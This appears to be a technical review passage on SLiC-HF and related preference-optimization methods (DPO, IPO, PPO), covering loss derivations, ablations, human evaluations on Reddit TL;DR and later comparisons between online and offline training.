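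Ranking by similarity to a reference can still help. Some CNN/DailyMail references contain the phrase "click here", left over from a web link. BART learned the phrase and produced it in 96 of its test summaries, while BRIO never did. Candidates with the phrase rarely scored well against their references, so the ranking placed them low, which ordinary likelihood training had no way to do.

*BRIDO* (2025) trains with the same contrastive loss as BRIO but ranks candidates by their similarity to one another instead of to the reference, with the aim of reducing hallucination. In the ICLR 2023 version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues acknowledged that their method relies on high-quality references, which are not always available. The rank loss doesn't need a reference, only a judgment of which of two candidates is better, and SLiC-HF took that judgment from human preferences.

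## SLiC-HF in May 2023: human preferences and the comparison with PPO

For SLiC-HF, Zhao and colleagues used OpenAI's Reddit TL;DR task and the roughly 64,000 human preference comparisons that OpenAI had published with it. None of the summaries in those comparisons came from Google's models, so the project also tested whether one lab can reuse preferences that another collected for its own models. The main model was a 770-million-parameter T5 (a Google family of encoder-decoder models), about a ninth the size of OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter PPO model.

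### The loss

Of the four calibration losses from 2022, Zhao and colleagues kept the rank loss, and of the two regularizers they kept cross-entropy. They chose both for their simplicity and because they suit pairwise preferences. The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log P_\theta(y^+ \mid x) + \log P_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big) \;-\; \lambda \log P_\theta(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x)$$

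Here $y^+$ is the preferred summary of the post $x$, $y^-$ is the rejected one, and $y_{\text{ref}}$ is a target text that keeps the model near what it learned in fine-tuning. The paper uses a margin $\delta$ of 1 and a learning rate of 0.00001 but does not report the weight $\lambda$, which makes exact replication harder.

The final recipe of 2022 used a margin of 10, so its hinge loss reached zero only when the preferred summary was about 22,000 times as probable as the rejected one. With SLiC-HF's margin of 1, the loss reaches zero much sooner, at a ratio of about 2.7, and after that only the cross-entropy term still changes the model.

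This is a raw hinge because it compares the model's log likelihoods without accounting for their values in the SFT model. The RSO paper later added a normalized hinge that subtracts those values. With the raw hinge, a pair that the SFT model already ranks correctly by 1 in log likelihood has no effect on training, while a pair that starts 20 behind can keep affecting it for a long time.

### Two sources of pairs

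The simplest way to get pairs is to take them from OpenAI's dataset. These direct pairs require no sampling and no second model, and Zhao and colleagues estimate that they take about as much engineering effort as ordinary fine-tuning. But OpenAI's models and Reddit users may write quite differently from the T5 model, and the loss would then adjust the probabilities of summaries that the model was unlikely to produce.

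The alternative is to let the SFT model write the summaries. For each training post, Zhao and colleagues sampled 8 summaries, choosing each token from the 40 most probable at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the most likely tokens even more likely. Another model, trained on the human comparisons, then ranked the 8. These SFT-sampled pairs contain text that the SFT model actually writes, but their labels come from a model imitating human judgment.

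### Scoring one summary or comparing two

Zhao and colleagues tried two kinds of labeling model. Both were T5 models with 11 billion parameters that gave their answers as text.

The reward model takes a post and one summary as input and outputs "Good" or "Bad". To train it, Zhao and colleagues split every human comparison into two examples, with the preferred summary labeled "Good" and the other "Bad". A new summary's score is the probability the model assigns to "Good". After scoring the 8 samples for a post, they drew 8 pairs from them.

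Splitting the comparisons this way loses information. "Good" means only that a labeler preferred the summary to the one beside it. A poor summary still gets "Good" if the other was poorer, even if it is worse than a "Bad" summary from another comparison. OpenAI's reward model has less of this problem because the Bradley–Terry loss trains it on the difference between the two scores within a pair.

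The ranking model reads a post and two summaries, A and B, and outputs the letter of the better one. Each human comparison supplied two training examples, one in each order, so the model could not do well by favoring a position. Labelers also compared summaries in pairs, so Zhao and colleagues expected the ranking model to be more accurate than the reward model. On held-out human comparisons, the ranking model chose the same summary as the labeler 73.23% of the time, and the reward model did so 71.34% of the time.

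Both figures are close to the 72% rate at which OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another, so there was probably little room for improvement. Zhao and colleagues also picked the best checkpoint of each model on the same held-out comparisons, which makes the figures slightly optimistic. Smaller T5 models did not converge reliably as labelers in their setup, so the team could not easily use a labeler with fewer than 11 billion parameters.

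### Ranking by tournament

A ranking model doesn't produce scores to sort by, so Zhao and colleagues ran a knockout tournament. For example, the SFT model might write four summaries of a post, $c_1$ to $c_4$.

| Round | Comparison | Winner | Training pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $c_1$ against $c_2$ | $c_2$ | $c_2$ preferred to $c_1$ |
| 1 | $c_3$ against $c_4$ | $c_3$ | $c_3$ preferred to $c_4$ |
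| 2 | $c_2$ against $c_3$ | $c_3$ | $c_3$ preferred to $c_2$ |

A set of $m$ candidates needs $m - 1$ calls to the ranking model, and each call produces one training pair. With 8 candidates that means 7 calls, while comparing every candidate with every other would take 28.

In a tournament with 8 candidates, the winner appears in three pairs, always as the preferred summary, and each of the other seven loses exactly once. Four of those seven lose in the first round and appear only as rejected summaries, while the other three also win at least once. Training therefore raises the winner's likelihood in all three of its pairs, but pushes a mediocre summary that won its first comparison in both directions. The tournament also leaves some pairs unranked, such as $c_1$ and $c_4$ in the example above, but the method doesn't need those labels.

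### The ablation

Zhao and colleagues compared the variants by win rate, the share of validation posts for which the 11-billion-parameter ranking model ranked the trained model's summary above the Reddit author's own. All rows use the 770-million-parameter T5.

| Training | Average words | ROUGE-2 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| References | 27.1 | – | 50% |
| SFT model | 23.6 | 12.87 | 44.96% |
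| Further fine-tuning on preferred summaries in OpenAI's data | 31.2 | 11.27 | 51.65% |
| Further fine-tuning on the best of 8 samples, by reward model | 27.7 | 12.41 | 63.24% |
| Further fine-tuning on the best of 8 samples, by ranking model | 28.3 | 12.69 | 65.43% |
| SLiC-HF, direct pairs | 41.0 | 11.58 | 82.92% |
| SLiC-HF, sampled pairs, by reward model | 38.4 | 11.48 | 82.42% |
| SLiC-HF, sampled pairs, by ranking model | 38.0 | 11.92 | 86.21% |

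ROUGE fell for every trained variant, as Zhao and colleagues expected, since preference training gives the model less reason to imitate the references.

The most informative contrast is between further fine-tuning, at 65.43%, and calibration, at 86.21%. Both methods used the same kind of samples, ranked by the same model, but they used the ranking differently. Further fine-tuning treats the best sample as a new reference and ignores the rest, so at most it can reproduce best-of-8 sampling, which is a fairly small change from the SFT model. Stiennon and colleagues give the KL divergence between best-of-N sampling and the SFT model as $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is about 1.2 for 8 samples, while two of their smaller PPO runs ended with divergences of 3.8 and 19.0. The hinge loss used in calibration also uses the rejected samples, so it can move the model beyond best-of-8 sampling. The obvious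 alternative explanation is length, since the calibrated model's summaries are about 10 words longer.

Zhao and colleagues also varied the target text in the cross-entropy term. With the ranking model's labels, the Reddit reference gave 86.21% and the best of the model's own 8 samples gave 85.51%. With the reward model's labels, the reference gave 82.42% and the best sample gave 83.52%. Calibration can therefore work without human-written references, which removes a limitation from 2022, although training the SFT model still requires them.

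A serious weakness of these win rates is that the ranking model that judged the summaries also labeled the training pairs for the best variant, so 86.21% partly measures how well the policy learned to match that model's preferences. Models trained on these comparisons can also favor worse summaries. Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to reference summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice. Their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the altered version higher about two thirds of the time, and their 6.7-billion-parameter model did so about a quarter of the time.

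The reward-model and direct variants used no labels from the judge and still won more than 82% of comparisons, so the circularity can't explain most of the gain. It may well explain some of the 3- or 4-point gap between the two labeling models.

Enlarging the T5 model raised the win rate much more than drawing extra samples. Using 64 samples per post instead of 8 raised it from 86.21% to 86.41% and lengthened the summaries to 40.5 words. With 11 billion parameters, the SFT model reached 62.34% and the calibrated model 96.10%. The judge agrees with people 73% of the time, so its 96% score is weak evidence of how often people would choose these summaries, and the human tests did not include the 11-billion-parameter models.

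### Why the direct variant would not settle

With direct pairs, the calibration loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer. This did not happen with sampled pairs. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the direct variant suffers from training on other models' summaries. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the general risk that a model trained on a fixed dataset can reach a low loss on it while its own outputs move outside the data.

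The raw hinge probably adds to the drift. Shorter summaries tend to have higher likelihood, so when people preferred the shorter of two summaries, the model often already gives it a sufficient lead and the pair contributes nothing. Pairs in which people preferred the longer summary usually stay active because that summary starts with a lower likelihood. The active pairs therefore mostly favor longer summaries, even if people chose the longer summary only slightly more often. In the sampled variant, all 8 candidates come from the same model and are probably closer in length, so the imbalance should be milder. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

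Zhao and colleagues addressed this by using the ranking model to pick the best checkpoint from the direct run. That checkpoint wrote summaries of 41 words on average and won 82.92% of comparisons. This makes the variant somewhat less appealing, because direct pairs were supposed to remove the need for an 11-billion-parameter labeling model, and in this experiment the variant needed one to decide when to stop. They recommend it for quick experiments, which seems about right.

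### What human raters chose

Zhao and colleagues then had people judge the summaries, which the 2022 work had not done. They hired raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, hid which system had written each summary and shuffled the order. Three raters compared the summaries of each post, and the majority vote decided which was preferred. Stiennon and colleagues had found that taking the majority of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, so the majority vote is a better measure than the single labels in the training data.

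The first test covered 100 validation posts and four summaries of each. The further fine-tuned model and SLiC-HF both used the ranking model's labels.

| | Reference | SFT model | Further fine-tuning | SLiC-HF | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' choice | 13% | 5% | 5% | 73% | 4% |
| Average quality (1 to 5) | 3.17 | 3.10 | 3.32 | 3.82 | – |
| Judged factual | 94.16% | 94.85% | 94.85% | 96.56% | – |

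This result greatly reduces the worry that evaluating with the ranking model was circular. Average human quality ratings put the four systems in the same order as the ranking model's win rates, with SLiC-HF far ahead on both. Zhao and colleagues also grouped the summaries by length relative to the reference and found that raters still gave SLiC-HF higher quality scores at comparable lengths.

The paper's claim that SLiC-HF is the most factual system has much weaker support. The percentages are consistent with 281 factual verdicts out of 291 for SLiC-HF and 276 out of 291 for the SFT model, a difference of five.

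The second set of tests compared SLiC-HF with OpenAI's work from 2020, two summaries at a time.

| Google's model | OpenAI's model | Raters' choice | Average quality | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 770 million | SFT, 6 billion | 56% to 44% | 3.59 and 3.48 | 23.7 and 24.6 |
| SLiC-HF, by ranking model | PPO, 6 billion | 66% to 34% | 3.85 and 3.61 | 36.9 and 33.0 |
| SLiC-HF, by reward model | PPO, 6 billion | 56% to 44% | 3.78 and 3.70 | 38.4 and 33.0 |

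Only the 66% to 34% result is statistically significant. Zhao and colleagues do not give the number of posts in these tests. With 100 posts, as in the four-way test, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 56 to 44 more than a quarter of the time.

### How much the win over PPO shows

Zhao and colleagues described SLiC-HF as a competitive alternative to PPO, and in their list of contributions they said their recipe outperforms it. The results in the table support a claim about the two finished systems, but it is much less clear what they show about the two training methods, because the systems differ in several other ways.

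Google used OpenAI's released summaries instead of running PPO itself. This avoided the risk of a careless PPO reimplementation. However, the compared systems had different pretrained models and architectures, and a single system from 2020 represented PPO.

The SFT comparison gives a rough way to correct for the different starting points. Raters chose Google's summaries 56% of the time before any preference training, and 56% of the time again when SLiC-HF with a reward model was compared with PPO with a reward model. At face value, the two methods improved the summaries by about the same amount, and Google kept the small lead it started with. Both splits are within the range of chance, so this is suggestive at best, but parity is the fairest reading of the data.

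The increase from 56% to 66% came from changing the ranking model, while the hinge loss, generator and sampling procedure stayed the same. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gain to pairwise comparison, since turning pairwise judgments into a score for each summary adds noise. Google's labeling model was also larger than OpenAI's reward model, at 11 billion parameters against about 6 billion, and Stiennon and colleagues had found that doubling a reward model's size raised its accuracy by about 1.8 points. But Zhao and colleagues note that the two labs' models were about equally accurate on the human comparisons. They consider it an advantage of SLiC that it only needs to know which of two summaries is better, while standard PPO needs a score. This advantage doesn't extend to Nash-MD, a later reinforcement learning method described by Calandriello and colleagues, which trains directly on a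 pairwise preference model.

Length also accounts for some of the win. SLiC-HF's summaries averaged 37 to 38 words and PPO's 33, and people tend to prefer longer summaries on this task. OpenAI had defined the task as writing summaries of fewer than 48 tokens, which is about 36 words at the usual three words per four tokens. PPO's average was near that limit and SLiC-HF's was slightly above it. Zhao and colleagues report that SLiC-HF's win rate was similar to PPO's once they controlled for length. The 66% figure therefore overstates the difference in quality, and it is more accurate to call SLiC-HF about as good as PPO.

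For decoding, Zhao and colleagues used beam search with a beam size of 4, while Stiennon and colleagues always took the most probable next token in their final evaluations. Calibrated models benefit from wider beams, so beam search may have helped SLiC-HF a little.

### Memory and compute

SLiC-HF can be the more practical choice without beating PPO, because if the two are about equal in quality, the one that needs fewer computing resources is better. Zhao and colleagues compared the resources each requires in some detail. In the table, one "model" means a network the size of the policy.

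| | PPO, as OpenAI ran it | SLiC-HF, sampled pairs | SLiC-HF, direct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in memory during training | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Models that each step updates | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Other models involved | reward, value, SFT | ranking | none |
| Summaries sampled | 1 million | about 800,000 | none |
| Sampling in parallel | one batch at a time | whole training set | – |

PPO uses all four models in its training loop. SLiC-HF finishes all its sampling and ranking before calibration starts, so only the policy has to be in memory during training. The same amount of memory could therefore fit a larger policy.

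Both methods sample about the same number of summaries, though the table's 800,000 for SLiC-HF may be a little low, since eight samples for each of 117,000 training posts would come to 936,000. PPO has to sample its batches one after another because it updates the policy after each one. OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter run used batches of 256, which means about 3,900 consecutive rounds of sampling. SLiC-HF's samples all come from the same frozen SFT model, so a lab with enough machines can draw them all at once. The encoder also reads each post only once for all 8 samples.

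The comparison makes SLiC-HF look somewhat more efficient than it was in the experiments, because it covers the calibration stage but leaves out training the ranking model, which had about 14 times as many parameters as the 770-million-parameter generator. Training that model was almost certainly the most memory-intensive step in the project, and the tournaments then required roughly 820,000 calls to it. PPO needs a reward model too, but the four-to-one saving applies to the whole pipeline only when the policy is at least as large as the ranking model. Zhao and colleagues also report no running times or GPU-days, so their compute can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 320 GPU-days.

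Zhao and colleagues gave another argument for leaving out the value function, the network PPO uses to estimate how good a summary will be from its first few words. That judgment would be very difficult for a person. They conjectured that errors in these estimates destabilize PPO, and that SLiC-HF is more stable because it uses only the preference between two finished summaries. This is plausible, but their experiments don't isolate the effect of the value function. OpenAI's own tests show only that a separate value network works better than one that shares its parameters with the policy.

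### Later comparisons of PPO with offline losses

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), SLiC-HF was technically the first modern direct alignment algorithm, meaning a method that optimizes a model on preferences without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Only SLiC-HF's direct variant strictly fits that definition. The method did not catch on, and DPO, which appeared later the same month, became the standard offline method. Offline methods train on a fixed set of responses, while online methods such as PPO keep sampling new ones from the model as it changes. Because DPO became the standard, most later controlled comparisons set PPO against DPO, and their results apply to SLiC-HF to the extent that its loss behaves like DPO's.

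*Unpacking DPO and PPO*, by Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), comes closest to the experiment that Google did not run. They started both methods from the same 13-billion-parameter SFT model, Tülu 2, and gave them the same preference pairs. DPO trained on the pairs directly, while PPO used a reward model trained on them. The SFT model averaged 56.8 across 11 benchmarks that cover reasoning, coding, safety and other skills.

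| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

Ivison and colleagues found that PPO beat DPO in every comparison, by 0.7 points on average. PPO was better at coding (by 2.9 points) and safety (2.3 points) but worse at truthfulness (2.5 points). The data mattered far more than the method, with DPO's average ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across the 14 datasets they tried. These results are consistent with rough parity on a task like summarization, with a small advantage for PPO.

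Ivison and colleagues also replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same data. The gain from best-of-N sampling over the SFT model rose from 5.8 to 10.3 points, but the average score after PPO training rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. If the same holds for summarization, Google's larger ranking model probably gave SLiC-HF less of an advantage than one would expect from the parameter counts.

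*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reported a much wider gap. The difference was moderate on dialogue, where GPT-4, as the judge, preferred PPO's answers 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with the rest ties. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of the test problems after supervised fine-tuning and 22.4% after PPO. After DPO on the dataset's own correct and incorrect programs, it solved none, and much of its output was meaningless code.

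Xu and colleagues' safety experiments come closest to SLiC-HF's two sources of pairs. DPO on an existing dataset produced safe answers 71.8% of the time, even after they had fine-tuned the starting model on the dataset's safe responses. They then sampled new answers from the same model, labeled them with a reward model and ran DPO on them, which is essentially the sample-and-rank recipe with a different loss. The share of safe answers rose to 86.7% after one round and 99.9% after three, compared with 99.5% for PPO from a weaker starting model. As safety rose, helpfulness fell, and it stayed well below PPO's.

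Sampling from the model did not close the gap with PPO on code. Xu and colleagues labeled sampled programs by running them against test cases, so the labels were nearly perfect. This iterated DPO still solved 34.2% of the introductory problems in the APPS benchmark, compared with 38.6% for the SFT model and 44.4% for PPO. TL;DR summaries are short, and the SFT model already writes reasonable ones, so many of its 8 samples are usable as preferred examples. On hard programming problems, the SFT model often produces no correct program, and Xu and colleagues had to use solutions from the dataset instead. Matching PPO on TL;DR is therefore poor evidence of matching it on tasks where good responses are rare.

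Xu and colleagues also provide the best defense of Google's decision to reuse OpenAI's summaries. Their first PPO run, with a batch size of 64, solved only 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, less than half the SFT model's score. Normalizing the reward signal, enlarging the batch and slowly updating the reference model toward the policy raised the score to 44.4%. A lab that stopped after the first run would have concluded that PPO was useless for code, so beating a home-made PPO baseline is weak evidence for an offline method. These results also support Zhao and colleagues' complaint that PPO requires expertise to tune.

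Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tried to find out which part of the online method matters. Instead of PPO, they used the same loss for online and offline training: IPO, a squared-error relative of DPO's loss. They trained 770-million-parameter T5 policies, the size that SLiC-HF used, on four datasets that included OpenAI's summaries. An 11-billion-parameter model took the place of human judges. At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, online training generally gave better responses on all four datasets, and its lead was larger on summarization and helpfulness than on the other two.

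Better or more varied data did not explain the difference. Tang and colleagues trained offline on all the pairs from an online run, shuffled, and on most datasets this barely helped. Training offline on pairs from a strong, fully trained policy didn't help much either. Pairs with at least one response from the SFT model worked better, probably because an offline method starts from the SFT model and learns most from text that model is likely to write. This fits the SLiC-HF finding that training on sampled pairs converges reliably. It also suggests that, because SLiC-HF samples only once, its pairs become less representative of the model's output after the first part of training.

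Tang and colleagues also found that the preferred responses in the dataset became less probable during training, most sharply in the offline runs. The loss can still fall if the rejected responses lose probability faster. The lost probability goes to text outside the pair, which may be how SLiC-HF's direct variant could lower its loss while its summaries kept getting longer.

In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared SLiC with other methods, including DPO. They trained seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters on the same mixture of preference data, changing only the settings specific to each method. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. DPO matched or beat SLiC at every size, but the gap was statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. Up to 7 billion, none of the methods did much better than supervised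 fine-tuning alone, so SLiC's disadvantage at the size Google used for its human tests may be negligible.

Their comparison also includes a version of PPO, which did about as well as DPO at every size except 30 billion parameters. This version differs greatly from OpenAI's method because it trained on the fixed responses in the dataset and replaced the reward model with a score of +1 for every preferred response and −1 for every rejected one. SLiC trained on the same fixed pairs, as in Google's direct variant, so the results provide little evidence of how the stronger sample-and-rank variant would have done.

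## Hinge and logistic losses compared: SLiC beside DPO, 2023 to 2024

DPO and the direct variant of SLiC-HF both train on fixed preference pairs and differ mainly in the loss. Unlike SLiC's hinge loss, DPO's logistic loss follows from the KL-penalized objective in a few lines of algebra.

### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the target policy $\pi^*$, which is the SFT distribution reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Solving that formula for the reward gives

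$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The reward of a response is therefore $\beta$ times the log of how much more probable the target policy makes it than the SFT model does, plus a constant for the prompt. Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible response. Fortunately, the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the constant cancels:

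$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

The three-response toy case from the background section provides a check. At $\beta = 0.5$, the target policy raised the probability of response C from 0.10 to 0.34 and lowered that of A from 0.60 to 0.28. The logs of the ratios of new to old probability are about 1.2 for C and −0.8 for A. Their difference is 2, and multiplying it by $\beta$ gives 1, the difference between the two rewards.

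The last step is to replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, and adjust its weights to make the human labels as probable as possible. Some shorthand makes the result easier to read. Let $g_\theta$ be the preferred response's lead in log likelihood under the current model, $g_{\text{SFT}}$ its lead under the SFT model, and $\rho$ the difference:

$$g_\theta = \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x), \qquad \rho = g_\theta - g_{\text{SFT}}$$

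The DPO loss for one pair is then

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta\rho) = \log\left(1 + e^{-\beta\rho}\right)$$

The raw lead is $g_\theta$, and the normalized lead $\rho$ measures how much that lead has changed from its value under the SFT model. Training starts from the SFT model, so every pair begins with $\rho = 0$ and a logistic loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69, which is the loss for a 50/50 prediction.

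DPO's derivation guarantees that it recovers the target policy only at the exact minimum of the loss, with enough data to determine that minimum. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proved that DPO matches the two-step process of fitting a reward model and then maximizing the KL-penalized reward, even when human preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. The proof requires the reward model's loss to have a minimum at finite rewards, a condition that fails when everyone prefers the same response in a pair.

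### Logistic regression and "almost" a support vector machine

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, the RSO paper, described DPO and SLiC in a common framework. They treated each preference pair as a classification problem, in which the model has to predict which response people preferred and its score is a multiple of the lead in log likelihood. In this view DPO is a logistic regression, and SLiC is "almost" a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that trains with the hinge loss. They compared three losses:

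| Loss | Formula for one pair | Becomes zero when |
|---|---|---|
| Raw hinge (SLiC-HF) | $\max(0,\, 1 - \gamma g_\theta)$ | $g_\theta \ge 1/\gamma$ |
| Normalized hinge | $\max(0,\, 1 - \gamma \rho)$ | $\rho \ge 1/\gamma$ |
| Normalized logistic (DPO) | $\log(1 + e^{-\gamma\rho})$ | never |

The slope $\gamma$ replaces SLiC's margin $\delta$. Taking $\gamma$ out of the raw hinge gives

$$\max(0,\, 1 - \gamma g_\theta) = \gamma \max\left(0,\, \tfrac{1}{\gamma} - g_\theta\right)$$

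which is SLiC's loss with $\delta = 1/\gamma$, multiplied by a constant. SLiC-HF's margin of 1 corresponds to a slope of 1, and the RSO paper's default slope of 0.05 corresponds to a margin of 20. The constant matters only when the loss has a second term. At a slope of 0.05, the hinge part is a twentieth as large as in SLiC's form, so the same regularization weight $\lambda$ would count for twenty times as much.

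DPO uses a single number for both the slope and the KL strength. Liu and colleagues separated them, with a default KL strength of 0.5 for choosing which responses to train on and a default slope of 0.05 in the loss. The two can then be tuned separately, but the logistic loss no longer targets the optimal policy for that KL strength, since the derivation requires $\gamma = \beta$.

The word "almost" refers to several differences. Liu and colleagues mention that they dropped SLiC's cross-entropy term, which had not improved their results much, and that SLiC ranks its candidates by tournament, but two other differences seem more important.

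An SVM minimizes the hinge loss plus a penalty on the size of its weights. Without the penalty, a classifier that separates the examples could meet any margin by scaling up its weights, so the penalty makes the SVM find the widest separation between the two classes. SLiC has no such penalty. The cross-entropy term, the small learning rate and a hinge loss that eventually reaches zero keep the model near its starting point, but none of these maximizes a margin in the SVM's sense.

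SLiC's hinge also differs in using raw log likelihoods. The derivation above shows that a difference in rewards corresponds to the normalized lead, so the raw lead is the wrong score for a classifier meant to model human preferences. Liu and colleagues introduced the normalized hinge to fix this and called it the SVM counterpart of DPO. *LiPO* (2024) also connects the normalized hinge to RankSVM, a 2002 method for learning rankings with a pairwise hinge loss.

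*Preference Goal Tuning* (2024) shows that as $\beta$ grows, DPO's loss divided by $\beta$ approaches $\max(0, -\rho)$, and that the two never differ by more than $\log 2 / \beta$. Since $-\rho$ equals $g_{\text{SFT}} - g_\theta$, this limit is a raw hinge whose margin is $g_{\text{SFT}}$, the SFT model's own lead on each pair. Replacing that margin with a constant $\delta$ gives SLiC-HF's loss.

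### Two losses with one name

Later papers and software use the name SLiC for both hinge losses, so it's often unclear which loss a "SLiC" result refers to. *3D-Properties* (2024) uses it for the raw hinge with a cross-entropy term, though it applies that term to the preferred response instead of a separate reference. *Cal-DPO* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) cites both the SLiC-HF and RSO papers for "SLiC" but gives the normalized hinge, with no cross-entropy term. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) also defines the SLiC loss with normalized likelihoods. *LiPO* avoids this ambiguity by calling the normalized version SLiC-norm.

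Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* has a "hinge" option that applies the loss to normalized likelihoods, and its documentation credits both the RSO and SLiC papers. Its `beta` setting is the reciprocal of the margin. PyTorch's fine-tuning library includes the same loss as `RSOLoss`, with a default slope of 0.1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents a normalized hinge as "SLiC-HF" and implements it with Hugging Face's option at a `beta` of 0.1. The guide's formula has both a margin $\delta$ and a slope $\beta$, so the loss reaches zero at a lead of $\delta/\beta$, not $\delta$ as the text says. In the code, it reaches zero at a lead of 10. Someone who follows the guide will therefore train with normalized likelihoods, a margin ten times as wide as the one Zhao and colleagues used in 2023, and without their cross-entropy term.

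### A pair with a longer preferred response

Suppose the SFT model gives the preferred response a log likelihood of −60 and the rejected one −40. After some training, the values are −55 and −48. With a margin of 1, the two hinge losses are:

| | Preferred | Rejected | Raw lead | Normalized lead | Raw hinge | Normalized hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | −60 | −40 | −20 | 0 | 21 | 1 |
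| After some training | −55 | −48 | −7 | 13 | 8 | 0 |

The normalized hinge is zero because the preferred response has gained 13 on the rejected one since training began. The raw hinge is 8 because the preferred response is still 7 behind.

A starting gap of −20 is common when the preferred response is longer. If people had preferred the shorter response, the raw gap would start at 20 and the raw hinge at zero. This imbalance probably added to the growth in summary length in SLiC-HF's direct variant. The normalized hinge avoids it because it starts at 1 whichever response people preferred.

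The target policy can also give the preferred response a lower probability than the rejected one. If the preferred response's reward is higher by 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the target policy adds 2 to the SFT model's log-probability difference, raising it from −20 to −18. The raw hinge with a margin of 1 keeps training the model until the difference is +1, far above the optimum for the KL-penalized objective.

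But normalizing has a drawback. In the example, the loss is zero while the model still assigns the rejected response about 1,100 times the probability of the preferred one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves more generally that, under the squared loss, a pair can reach zero loss with its responses still in the wrong order if the preferred response starts too far behind. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) makes a similar point about DPO and treats it as a failure.

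Whether this is a failure depends on how the model will generate text. SLiC was originally meant to make the most probable response the best one, so that beam search would work, and this requires the raw probabilities to rank responses correctly. If the model samples its responses, comparing one long response with one short one matters much less, because probability is spread over many more long responses. The normalized losses therefore suit sampling better, and there is a good argument for the raw hinge loss only when the model uses search.

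The raw hinge also doesn't need the SFT model during training. This is a small advantage when the pairs are fixed, because the SFT model's two log likelihoods per pair can be computed once in advance. Hugging Face offers this precomputation as an option.

### How much each pair counts

The SFT log likelihoods are constants, so they disappear from the gradient. For all three losses, an update on a pair moves the weights in the same direction, the one that raises $\log \pi_\theta(y^+)$ and lowers $\log \pi_\theta(y^-)$. The losses differ only in how much weight they give the pair. Leaving out the constant factor $\gamma$, the hinge weight is 1 below the margin and 0 above it, and the logistic weight is $\sigma(-\gamma\rho)$. With $\gamma = 0.05$, the weights are:

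| Normalized lead | Normalized hinge | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 60 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.01 |

The logistic loss gives the most weight to pairs the model gets badly wrong and a little to pairs it gets comfortably right. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting and counted every pair fully, the model could degenerate. Their unweighted version amounts to a hinge loss with an infinite margin, which suggests that a hinge loss works only if its margin is small enough for many pairs to reach it.

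Neither type of loss controls the individual likelihoods. In the worked example, the preferred response rose from −60 to −55 and the rejected one fell from −40 to −48. If they had instead fallen to −65 and −58, both leads and all three losses would be the same, even though the preferred response had become less probable. Xiao and colleagues identify this as a shared weakness of DPO, IPO and SLiC. The cross-entropy term in SLiC-HF gives some protection because it directly raises the likelihood of a good response. The normalized hinge loss in the RSO paper has no such term.

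### What each loss learns when people disagree

Suppose a fraction $p$ of people prefer response $y_1$ to $y_2$, and let $s = \gamma\rho$ be the model's score gap in favor of $y_1$. The expected hinge loss is

$$p \max(0,\, 1 - s) + (1-p)\max(0,\, 1 + s)$$

For $s$ between −1 and 1, this simplifies to $1 - (2p-1)s$, which falls as $s$ rises whenever $p$ is above one half. When $s$ is above 1, only the second term remains, and it rises with $s$. The minimum is therefore at $s = 1$ for any majority that is not unanimous.

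For the logistic loss, the slope of the expected loss is $\sigma(s) - p$, which is zero at $s = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Azar and colleagues' IPO method uses the squared loss, which is $(s-1)^2$ in the same notation. Averaged over both possible labels, this loss has its minimum at $s = 2p - 1$.

| Share who prefer $y_1$ | Hinge | Logistic | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | anything from −1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
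| 60% | 1 | 0.41 | 0.2 |
| 95% | 1 | 2.94 | 0.9 |
| 100% | 1 or more | no finite minimum | 1 |

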